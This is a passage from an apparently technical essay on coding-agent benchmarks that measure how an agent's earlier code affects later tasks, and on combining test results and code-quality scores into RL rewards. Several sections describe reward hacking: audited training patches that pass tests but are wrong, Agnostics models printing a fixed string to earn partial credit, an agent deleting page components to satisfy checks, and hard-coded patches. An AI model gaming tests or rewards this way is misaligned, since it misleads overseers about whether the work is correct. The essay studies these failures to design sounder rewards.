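Chen and colleagues set γ to at least 1, so that later rounds count for more, because they expect the damage from poor early decisions to appear late. Comparing two agents with the same average but opposite trends shows the effect most clearly.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
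| Improving | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Declining | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the improving agent gets (0.4 + 1.6 + 4.8) / 14. As γ grows, the last round outweighs all the others, and the score approaches the agent's result in that round. A rising curve doesn't prove that the early code was a good foundation, since an agent that attempts little in its first rounds has the same curve.

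Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers. Most fully solved fewer than half of the tasks. Raising γ moved the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up the ranking and the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models down, while Claude models stayed near the top throughout. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. However, the prompts forbid both agents to run tests, so the programmer could not catch a regression in the round that caused it. A coding agent in ordinary use would usually run the test suite before finishing.

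*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger steps. It grouped the commits between two releases of a project into milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality, and identified which ones depend on others. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages, and the developers' original change for a milestone averages 570 lines. In the continuous setting, an agent builds each milestone on top of its own earlier code. In the independent setting, it starts each milestone from the code the project's developers had at that point.

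Scores were over 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1% on the scikit-learn milestones.

These scores allow partial credit. Recall is the share of the milestone's fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed. Precision is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "broken" counts the pass-to-pass tests that now fail, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. The average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes all 17 and breaks another 17 has a recall of 1, a precision of 18/35 and a score of about 0.68, even though it broke fewer than 0.3% of the existing tests. Over a project, the agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but precision levelled off as regressions accumulated. No configuration completed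 more than 13.37% of the milestones with every test passing.

The same milestones appear in both settings, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall from 80% to 38%. But the settings differ in more than the inherited code. A continuous run is one long session in which the harness repeatedly has to compress the agent's record of its work. A single early mistake can also make tests fail at dozens of later milestones, lowering the score on each. The 80% partly reflects how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. Their annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately and added missing details to the specifications until leading models reached 80% to 90%. The 42-point fall therefore overstates how much the agents' code harmed later work.

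### Holding the later task fixed

When an agent fails a task within a single sequence, it is impossible to tell whether the cause was the task's difficulty or the code the agent inherited. If an agent writes the invoice export and then fails to add the decimal separator, the export code may be poor, or the separator may have been too hard for the agent anyway. Comparing two agents' sequences doesn't solve the problem, because a more capable agent both writes better code and copes better with bad code. In SWE-CI, the architect also derives its requirements from the current code, so after the first round two agents no longer work on the same requests.

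The remedy is a paired design. The evaluator runs the same later task twice, with the same model, harness, instructions and tests, and varies only the code it starts from. If Y is 1 when the agent solves the task and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of the inherited code is

Δ = average of (Y from the agent's code − Y from the developers' code)

The task's difficulty affects both runs and cancels out. The remaining difference depends on the later task and its tests. Patch B would look worse than patch A only if the request touched the formatting code and the tests checked both the printed and the exported invoices. If the tests checked only the printed invoice, an agent that missed the second copy of the code would still pass.

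*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from existing benchmarks with a framework called CodeThread. The framework takes a benchmark task and deletes the bodies of the functions involved, keeping their names and parameters. A model writes a description of what the missing functions should do, and an agent implements them. The same agent then attempts the original benchmark issue as the second task, once on its own version of the functions and once on the version the project's developers wrote.

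The agent's version must pass all the pass-to-pass tests, so that its tested behavior matches the original code's. It must also fail all the fail-to-pass tests, so that the later bug still needs fixing. Patel and colleagues say that this filter keeps a large majority of the tasks, but of 1,377 candidates, their full results cover only 754 for MiniMax M2.5 and 704 for GLM 4.7. The comparison therefore covers roughly the better half of the agents' code. However, the filter also discards any rewrite that happened to fix the later bug, even though the agent's code would have been the better starting point in that case.

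For the main comparison, Patel and colleagues used the tasks that passed the filter for all four models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The abstract gives the largest drop as 13.1%, meaning percentage points. GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks when building on human code and 32.0% when building on its own, a relative drop of 29%.

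That is the most extreme result in the main comparison. Averaged over the four models and all 406 shared tasks, the drop is about 5.5 points. GPT-5 shows no overall difference. Its 12.5-point fall on FeatBench, a set of feature requests, comes from two tasks out of 16. That is too small a sample to support the suggestion that maintainability problems show up most in feature work. Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, 8.2 points, and bug fixes the smallest, 4.1.

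### What distinguishes the code that causes trouble

To find out why agent code did worse, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases where the two starting points gave different results. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of these cases, and only on its own code in 35.7%. They fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data to see which features predicted that the agent would succeed only on the human code.

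Four static metrics of the first patch had no predictive value: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (a variant that penalises nesting), Halstead volume (which counts operators and operands) and the number of statements. Their odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means no association. In SlopCodeBench, erosion also did not predict the next checkpoint's pass rate. In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues report that all 20 models did worse than human code on the maintainability index, a score based partly on cyclomatic complexity, although 15 of them did better on Pylint, a Python linter. They conclude that models write superficially tidy code that is hard to maintain. The results above weaken that conclusion, because an index built from such metrics may have little to do with whether the next change succeeds.

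The clearest signal in the code was a change to input checks or error handling. An agent might raise an error for a value the original code accepted, or fill in a default where the original would have stopped with an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human code worked by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92), which would turn odds of 60 to 40 into about 73 to 27.

Deng and colleagues describe a similar change in Nushell, a command-line shell. The agent had to make the program report an error when a `break` statement appears outside a loop. It deleted the function that checks for a surrounding loop and suppressed that error throughout. The tests passed only because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the misplaced `break`.

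Two other features that don't describe the inherited code were also significant. The agent was more likely to succeed only on the human code when the task was fairly easy, and when its second patch was longer on its own code than on the human code. A longer second patch could as easily be a sign that the agent was struggling with the code as a cause of failure.

The regression explains little of the variation (McFadden's R², a measure of fit, is 0.069), probably in large part because of chance. Patel and colleagues ran each condition once, and an agent that attempts the same task twice will often succeed once and fail once. Only the agent code worked in 162 of the 454 disagreements. If chance produces equally many disagreements in each direction, it could account for up to twice that number, or 324.

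A model also judged whether an agent had changed the error handling. A human check confirmed 48 of 50 of its classifications, and a second model gave a similar odds ratio, so the labels seem sound. The causal link is less certain. The same judge examined 262 failures on agent code that behaved differently from the original, and traced 20.6% of them to the difference. Patel and colleagues cannot explain most of the rest.

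### Failures that the next agent inherits

CodeThread excludes first patches that break existing tests, but agents in real use also leave behind incorrect code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include such cases in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three real changes in historical order, with hidden tests for each change. Before accepting an episode, they replayed the developers' three patches and confirmed that the tests for earlier changes still passed after each patch. They left out tests of behaviour that a later patch deliberately redefined.

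An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Each attempt starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. Pan and colleagues ran five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and collected 1,996 pairs of attempts.

All ten combinations solved fewer later tasks on their own code. The average drop was 5.6 points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so noise between runs doesn't explain the later drop. Under a stricter measure, which also requires all the tests from earlier changes to pass, the drop was 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then split the pairs of runs by whether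 the agent's starting code already failed any of those earlier tests.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Strict success from developers' code | Strict success from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

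Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave consists mainly of failing tests, and that correct agent code is as good a starting point as human code. Some of the gap under the strict standard is nearly automatic, because an "inherited failure" usually means that the agent didn't solve the previous task. In 28% of these cases it had produced no valid change. The developers' version starts with that task solved, but with the agent's version, the agent must also repair an old failure that nobody mentioned and whose tests it can't see.

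The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is better evidence of real harm. The loss is still 4.4 points when the inherited code runs but gives wrong results.

An example from a library that reads patch files shows how this happens. The first task was to add a helper that reads a patch from a string. The agent split the string into lines and lost the line endings, which made the hidden tests fail. The next task was to let the library's main constructor accept strings as well. When the agent started from the developers' code, it wrapped the string so that it behaved like an open file, and passed. When it started from its own code, it copied its earlier line-splitting approach into the constructor and failed for the same reason.

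### Where the two studies conflict

The overall gaps are almost the same, about 5.5 points in CodeThread and 5.6 in SWE-Maintain, but the explanations conflict. All the agent code in CodeThread passes the existing tests and still causes a loss, whereas in SWE-Maintain the loss nearly disappears once the earlier tests pass.

Part of the conflict comes from imprecise estimates. On the strict measure, after removing tasks that the earlier code had already solved, Pan and colleagues report a difference of +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1) and say this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. For the new task alone, the difference is −1.1 points (interval −3.8 to +1.6), which is compatible with a modest disadvantage, but hardly with one as large as CodeThread's average.

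The designs also expose the later agent to different amounts of inherited code. In CodeThread, the agent has just rewritten the functions that the next issue concerns. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' patches change a median of 17 lines, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to earlier ones, and only 122 change a file that an earlier patch also changed. SWE-Maintain is therefore closer to ordinary maintenance work, but CodeThread is better at detecting a problem in a particular piece of code, because awkward code can do little harm to a task that never touches it.

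Passing the tests may also be weaker evidence of correct code in CodeThread than in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread's pass-to-pass tests cover whatever the project's developers happened to test, which may include little about how the deleted functions handle bad input, while SWE-Maintain's hidden tests target each earlier change. Some of the agent code in CodeThread may therefore contain errors that better tests would have caught. If so, the error-handling result is unsurprising. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two studies, although neither tested it. Both would then be measuring mostly the harm done by wrong or altered behaviour, and neither would have shown that correct but convoluted code makes an agent fail at the next task.

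The agent's code may also have been acceptable and merely different from what later code relied on. A second SWE-Maintain episode involves a scheduling library that had to run under Python 3, where the old function `xrange` no longer exists. The developers defined a replacement for the whole module, while the agent changed only the places that used `xrange`. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history then used the developers' replacement, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The agent's fix was arguably short-sighted, but if the project had actually adopted it, the developers would have noticed the missing name as soon as they wrote the new code. Both benchmarks take their later tests from projects that grew around human code, which gives human code an advantage unrelated to its quality. Models may also remember some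 of that code from training.

For a reward designer, SWE-Maintain supports putting effort into tests first, especially keeping the tests of earlier tasks and running them after every change. CodeThread adds that those tests should cover invalid inputs and errors in the functions a patch touches. Neither study gives much support to a penalty for complexity. Pan and colleagues compared six properties of the agents' earlier changes with the developers', including size, complexity and how many other parts of the program they affected, and none predicted when agent code would cause a later failure. There were only 36 such failures, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Whether the earlier change was to functions that the next task also needed did help predict failures, but an agent can't know in advance which functions those will be.

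Pan and colleagues go too far when they advise practitioners that they don't need to review agent code for style or structure to protect later maintenance. Their sequences contain at most two inherited changes, and the gap was still growing at the second.

Both studies also measure averages over many tasks. If about half of later runs succeed, an evaluator would need around 1,250 runs on each of two versions of a program to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6-point difference in success rate at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs is feasible for comparing agents but far too many for scoring a single patch, which makes later outcomes hard to use as a training reward.

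### Costs that a success rate misses

An agent can complete a later task but need extra effort because of the state of the project. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines outdated lines in the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Agents almost always followed an outdated test command. In 130 of the 133 runs that took an outdated path, they then found the right location, mostly by searching the repository, and completed the task without correcting the file. The next agent then has to repeat the search. A success rate doesn't capture this extra work, so a measure of maintainability should also record effort. Pan and colleagues did so for the 325 pairs that succeeded from both starting points. The typical agent used only about 3% more tokens on its own code, although the figure was 19% with OpenHands.

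Agents can also complete later tasks by avoiding the old code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents reuse their own earlier functions less as a chain of tasks goes on. The reuse rate fell by 8 to 24 points between the second task and the last, even though each request listed those functions. An agent that writes new formatting code for every feature can pass each task, but anyone who later needs to change the decimal separator will have to edit every copy.

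Whoever changes the code later may well be human, and people may find different things difficult than agents do. Patel and colleagues didn't test people building on agent code because they would have had to recruit too many developers. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants were then randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the second group took, or in the quality of the resulting code, between solutions written with AI and those written without it. However, they ran the study in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and a developer worked alongside the assistant throughout,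 which doesn't happen in a training rollout.

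## Making the test-based part of the reward match the task

SWE-Maintain suggests putting effort into the tests first, which means making sure that they distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Tests can produce false positives, where a wrong patch passes, and false negatives, where a correct patch fails.

### What a wrong test teaches

False positives occur in real training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that other researchers had kept for training coding agents because each passed its task's tests. One patch repaired a registry of lexers (components that split source text into tokens) but loaded only 400 of the 589. Another set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the user had turned off the option that allows this.

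Tests can also reject correct solutions, as in one task from SWE-bench Verified. The task is to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct patch that uses any other function name therefore fails with an import error.

Suppose an agent fixes that issue correctly four times but happens to choose the right name only once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1.73 for the fix with the right name and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then pushes the model away from three correct fixes and towards guessing or remembering the name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 remembering a parameter that a task's tests need but the issue doesn't explicitly request. The model recalled from the project's release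 notes that a later version had introduced it.

A simple model shows how much the two errors weaken the signal. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong patch passes and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct one fails. A wrong patch then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one 1 − ρ⁻, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that comparing rollouts within a group removes the constant ρ⁺, the rate at which tests pass wrong patches. This leaves a signal scaled by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the tests' two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, and training still favours correct patches. If the two rates add up to more than 1, J is negative and training favours wrong patches.

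Experiments with random errors are consistent with this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems while inverting all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. The final score stayed within 1 point of training without errors at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though these differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

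Random errors partly cancel out over a long training run, but a weak test accepts the same wrong patch every time. To test whether this persistence matters, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 short Python problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with about a hundred generated tests per problem. The stricter tests raised the pass rate on held-out problems by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

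Of 2,821 solutions that the original tests rewarded but the stricter tests rejected, Zhang's audit found 47.57% to be actually wrong. But the share of such solutions did not grow over 400 training steps, so the model was apparently not learning to produce them. This is reassuring for small models writing single functions, but it is weak evidence about an agent working in a whole repository, where there are many more ways to pass the tests without solving the task.

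Rajan ran 873 of the accepted patches alongside the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the issue describes. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. No person labelled the cases. A model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes, and the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% under other ways of combining the model reviews.

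### How many tasks have faulty tests

OpenAI's February audit covered 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified (27.6%), chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

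The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI's selection also favours finding tests that reject good work, because problems with tests that are too weak are easy to pass and would rarely reach the sample. The maintainers in METR's study rarely found that tests had rejected good work, but METR did not pick its issues for being hard to pass.

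OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

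The company that made these estimates also has its own models scored on these benchmarks, so it has some interest in blaming failures on the tests. Models can also pass some "broken" tasks. OpenAI puts the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro at 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

The benchmark's later history supports the finding that faults are widespread. According to Rajan, the second version of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then had a model write deliberately wrong patches for 100 tasks in the new version, and on 23 of those tasks at least one wrong patch passed the tests.

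Designers can have a model write better tests, but 61.9% of the repair tests in Rajan's experiment failed on the reference solution. Running every new test against the reference catches these but misses tests that are too narrow, because the reference uses the exact names and wording they require. To catch those, a designer needs a second correct solution that looks different, like the unusual ones written to check FrontierCode's rubrics.

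### Filtering out tasks that cannot be graded fairly

Repair takes time, and a training set with thousands of tasks remains useful if some are removed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers filter tasks. They start with tasks that have working fail-to-pass tests and use an agent to judge whether those tests suit the request.

The agent receives the instruction, the test script and a working copy of the project, and in some versions the reference patch. It reads files and runs commands to find out what the tests actually check. It then grades the clarity of the instruction on a four-step scale, from well defined to nearly impossible to understand. It also grades whether the tests agree with the instruction, are stricter than it, or are more lenient. The system repeats the inspection, takes a majority vote on each grade, and combines the two results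 into a single label.

The tasks that fail show that an automatic pipeline can produce badly flawed tasks. One task's entire instruction is "do-while loop", but its tests also check two unrelated operators. Another task's instruction refers the reader to a private Slack channel. A third describes an import error, but its tests check physics calculations. The tests for a fourth require an output message that includes the original programmer's typo.

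The Qwen team compared the agent's verdicts with human labels, using three votes each time:

| What the agent had | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match instruction: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task, project and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The same plus worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The same plus examples and reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

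Precision here is presumably the share of approved tasks that were good, and recall the share of good tasks that the agent approved. If so, about a quarter of the tasks the agent passes as matching don't match, even when it has the reference patch. Judging the match is harder than judging clarity because the agent has to work out from source code what a test covers. The human-labelled set was also small. The recall figures are consistent with 47 matching tasks in total, so one task changes recall by about 2 points.

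The filter also changed how the Qwen team interprets failures, because tasks that one of its models never solved in repeated attempts were much more often low quality than tasks the model usually solved. A designer who looks for hard tasks by picking those with the lowest solve rates will therefore collect many that nobody could solve fairly.

Training on the filtered tasks gave better results than training on the unfiltered ones on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This is modest support, particularly since SWE-bench Pro has so many faulty tests of its own. (The Qwen team also monitors the agents' behaviour during training, because a sound task doesn't prevent an agent from looking up the answer.)

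In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained on a filtered set of about 3,000 tasks did better than one trained on roughly 8,000 tasks built without cleaning or filtering, on all three evaluations they compared. Their pipeline reviews every assertion in the tests and removes any requirement that the task statement doesn't support. For instance, if the statement requires a certain type of error, the tests check the type but not the wording. Later, an agent attempts each task four times, and another agent looks for correct solutions that failed and incorrect ones that passed. The pipeline also drops tasks that a strong model always or never solves, so some of the benefit probably comes from a better range of difficulty rather than better tests.

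### Hidden tests need complete instructions

An agent that can't see the tests can't write code for the particular cases they contain, as patch C did with the invoices. Ye and colleagues keep the tests outside the agent's environment and add them only for grading, so the agent has to decide for itself what to check.

But hiding the tests also means that an agent can meet an unstated requirement only by luck. An agent that could read the diagram tool's tests would see the name `get_annotation`. Hidden tests therefore work best when the instructions state everything the tests check.

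In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an agent on 1,700 tasks written this way. They work at Surge AI, which produces such tasks. For the 1,000 tasks set in existing repositories, experts wrote out the edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and the behaviour that must not change, and hidden tests check each requirement.

One evaluation task of this kind listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The eighteenth was to write two functions as methods of a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere in the file, and passed 121 of 137 tests. This was a real failure because the instruction had specified where the functions belonged.

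### When a whole group teaches nothing

Under a pass/fail reward, that nearly complete attempt earns the same zero as an empty patch. How often a whole group ties, and so teaches nothing, depends on how hard the task is. Suppose each of G rollouts passes with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is q multiplied by itself G times, and the chance that all of them fail is the same with 1 − q. Either outcome leaves the group without a signal, so

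P(no signal) = q^G + (1 − q)^G

For a group of 8 and q = 0.1, this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. At q = 0.05 it is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so about two thirds of the groups are wasted. At q = 0.5 it is under 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so 43% of groups are also wasted when the agent solves a task nine times in ten.

Larger groups reduce the waste. Ye and colleagues run 32 rollouts per task, which cuts it to about 3% at q = 0.1 but takes four times the compute per task. Partial credit instead gets a signal from the differences between failed rollouts, by rewarding each rollout for the share of tests it passes. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests, Mehta and colleagues found that the untrained model's median failed run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour.

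A reward based on the share of tests passed depends heavily on which tests are counted. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a repository agent with the plain share of all tests passed as its reward, and its performance soon collapsed. Most tests in a repository check existing behaviour, so a patch that changes nothing already scores highly. An agent that attempts the task gains a little for each new test it passes and risks losing as much for each old one it breaks. Some functions may also have many more tests than others, and easy tests outnumber hard ones.

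Balancing new and existing tests prevented the collapse but did not beat a pass/fail reward on SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on the harmonic mean of the two pass rates solved 34.45% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 34.63% for the model trained on pass/fail. Some other variants beat pass/fail by about 3 points on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. These results mostly agree with *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, in which models trained with partial credit and with pass/fail learned to solve nearly the same problems.

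Xu and colleagues' own method reached 38.30%. It treats tests that pass and fail on the same patches as one group, so sixteen tests of one missing feature count once. It gives more weight to groups that fewer kinds of patch satisfy, and none to tests that every patch passes. The weights change as the agent improves. The method also scores the code at intermediate points in the rollout, so the weighting does not account for all of the gain.

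Partial credit can harm training if it rewards something other than completing part of the task. *Agnostics* (2025), a project that trained models to write code in less common languages, gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without crashing but produced the wrong output. The models began to submit "draft" programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

### A gate that protects existing behaviour

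Mehta and colleagues give partial credit only for the requested behaviour, and make all of it conditional on leaving existing behaviour intact:

R = [every pass-to-pass test passes] × (requested checks passed / all requested checks)

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A patch that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 3/12 = 0.25. A patch that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0 × 12/12 = 0. The table below compares this rule with the two simpler ones for a task of that size.

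| Patch | Requested checks (of 12) | Existing tests (of 100) | Pass/fail | Share of all tests | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Part of the feature | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Nearly all of it | 11 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| All of it, one regression | 12 | 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

If these four patches form a group, a pass/fail reward gives no signal, and rewarding the share of all tests passed scores the last two equally. Under the gated reward, the advantages are −0.78, −0.11, +1.67 and −0.78, so training reinforces the nearly finished feature and discourages the finished one with a regression as much as an empty patch.

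The gate prevents a model from earning reward for new behaviour that breaks old behaviour. One task asked the model to stop a website's elements from shifting as a page loads, without removing anything visible. The untrained model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components. Without a gate, scoring only the requested checks would have rewarded the deletion. Subtracting a small penalty for each regression would also have rewarded it whenever it satisfied enough new checks.

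However, the gate penalizes breaking one test as much as breaking a hundred, and a group in which every rollout breaks a test again gives no training signal. Such groups may not be common, since 84% of the untrained model's failed DeepSWE runs kept every existing test passing.

Flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, are a bigger problem. If each of N existing tests fails spuriously with probability ε, independently of the others, a correct patch loses its whole reward with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001 and N = 100, that probability is 9.5%. The average SWE-Milestone task has 6,218 existing tests, so at the same ε almost no correct patch would receive any reward. Even with ε = 0.00001, 6% of correct patches would lose their reward.

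These errors also affect individual rollouts, which seems to do more harm than errors across whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual rollouts 10% of the time, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 when they inverted whole groups at the same rate and 0.884 without errors. However, they ran the individual-rollout condition only twice, and their errors included both false passes and false failures.

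Ye and colleagues screen for unstable tests by running the reference solution four times in fresh containers and requiring a pass each time. That catches the worst cases, but a test suite that fails spuriously one time in ten still has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing the screen. A designer using a gate could also rerun any existing test that fails before setting the reward to zero. This would clear most random failures and still catch most real regressions.

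Some requests require changing old behaviour. If a customer wants a different decimal separator, any test for the old one should fail. The definition of a pass-to-pass test handles the simplest cases, because it excludes any test that the reference solution breaks. But this makes the list of tests depend on the reference solution's choices. If the original programmer happened to leave an error message unchanged, a test of its exact wording stays in the gate, and an agent that improves the message as part of a sound redesign gets zero reward. That zero is fairer if the instruction states what must not change, as it does in Mehta and colleagues' tasks.

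The gate might even encourage worse structure. Patch B, which copies the formatting code, leaves every existing function untouched and is very unlikely to break an old test. If patch A had to make that code more general before reusing it, it could break the printed invoices, and a single mistake would lose it the entire reward. An agent might therefore learn to copy code instead of reusing it. Mehta and colleagues' trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, but those benchmarks measure behaviour rather than structure, and a single training run can't show what the gate itself contributed.

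## Combining correctness and code quality in one reward

Patches A and B get the same reward if it depends only on tests. To separate them, a designer has to add a quality score from a static analyser, a rubric or a learned model. The way the reward function combines the two scores into one number determines how many more tests a patch with cleaner code can fail and still earn the same reward.

### Four formulas and four patches

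Let c be 1 if a patch passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be a quality score between 0 and 1. Suppose a grader gives patch A a q of 0.9, B 0.3, C 0.6 and D 0.95. D puts the columns in the wrong order, but its code is the tidiest of the four.

A weighted sum adds the two scores:

R = c + λq

The weight λ is the value of a perfect quality score relative to passing the tests. A designer can also give quality credit only to passing patches:

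R = c × (1 + λq)

With ordered levels, quality ranks the patches within each level, and a gap separates failing patches from passing ones:

R = 0.1q if the patch fails, and 0.5 + 0.5q if it passes

Finally, a minimum threshold τ turns quality into a second test, much like FrontierCode's blockers:

R = 1 if c = 1 and q ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

| Reward | A (reuses code) | B (copies code) | C (hard-coded) | D (fails) |
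|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| Credit only for passing patches, λ = 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Ordered levels | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Threshold, τ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At λ = 2, the weighted sum gives D, which doesn't work, a higher score than B, which does. The two scores are equal when 0.95λ = 1 + 0.3λ, or λ = 1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54, and D scores higher above that. More generally, a failing patch scores higher than a passing one when λ times the difference in quality exceeds 1. Since that difference can't be larger than 1, any λ below 1 keeps every passing patch ahead of every failing one.

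This guarantee no longer holds if c is the share of tests passed. A patch that passes 90% of its tests then loses only 0.1 in reward, and at λ = 0.5 a quality score 0.2 higher makes up for that loss.

Every design in the table rewards C more than B, and the threshold ties C with A. No choice of λ or τ fixes this, because neither score reflects that C works only for the invoices in the tests. A short table of expected answers may even look tidy to a grader. Catching C requires a hidden test with a different invoice, which changes its c to 0. Its reward then drops to 0.30 under the weighted sum with λ = 0.5, 0.06 under the ordered levels, and zero under the other two designs.

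### How much correctness an agent will give up

Ranking individual patches correctly doesn't guarantee that training will keep the pass rate up. Suppose an agent can copy code in the style of B and pass 90% of the time, or reuse code in the style of A and pass with some lower probability p. Assume that its quality score is 0.3 or 0.9 respectively, whether or not the attempt passes. The reuse style earns more on average once p exceeds a break-even rate:

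| Reward | Lowest pass rate at which reuse pays |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 60% |
| Credit only for passing patches, λ = 0.5 | 71% |
| Ordered levels | 58% |
| Threshold, τ = 0.5 | anything above 0% |

For instance, if only passing patches earn credit, the reuse style is worth 1.45p and the copying style 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035, so they break even at p ≈ 0.71. A designer would have to lower λ to about 0.04 to limit the loss to two percentage points.

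The threshold gives up the most correctness because code below it gets no reward even when it works. This suits a project that would never merge such code, but it works much less well with a noisy grader, since a small error near the threshold is enough to deny a correct patch its entire reward.

### When a small weight has a large effect

The average rewards above leave out the training loop's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group where every rollout fails, a weighted sum reduces to r = λq, and the advantage is

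A_i = (λq_i − λ mean(q)) / (λ std(q)) = (q_i − mean(q)) / std(q)

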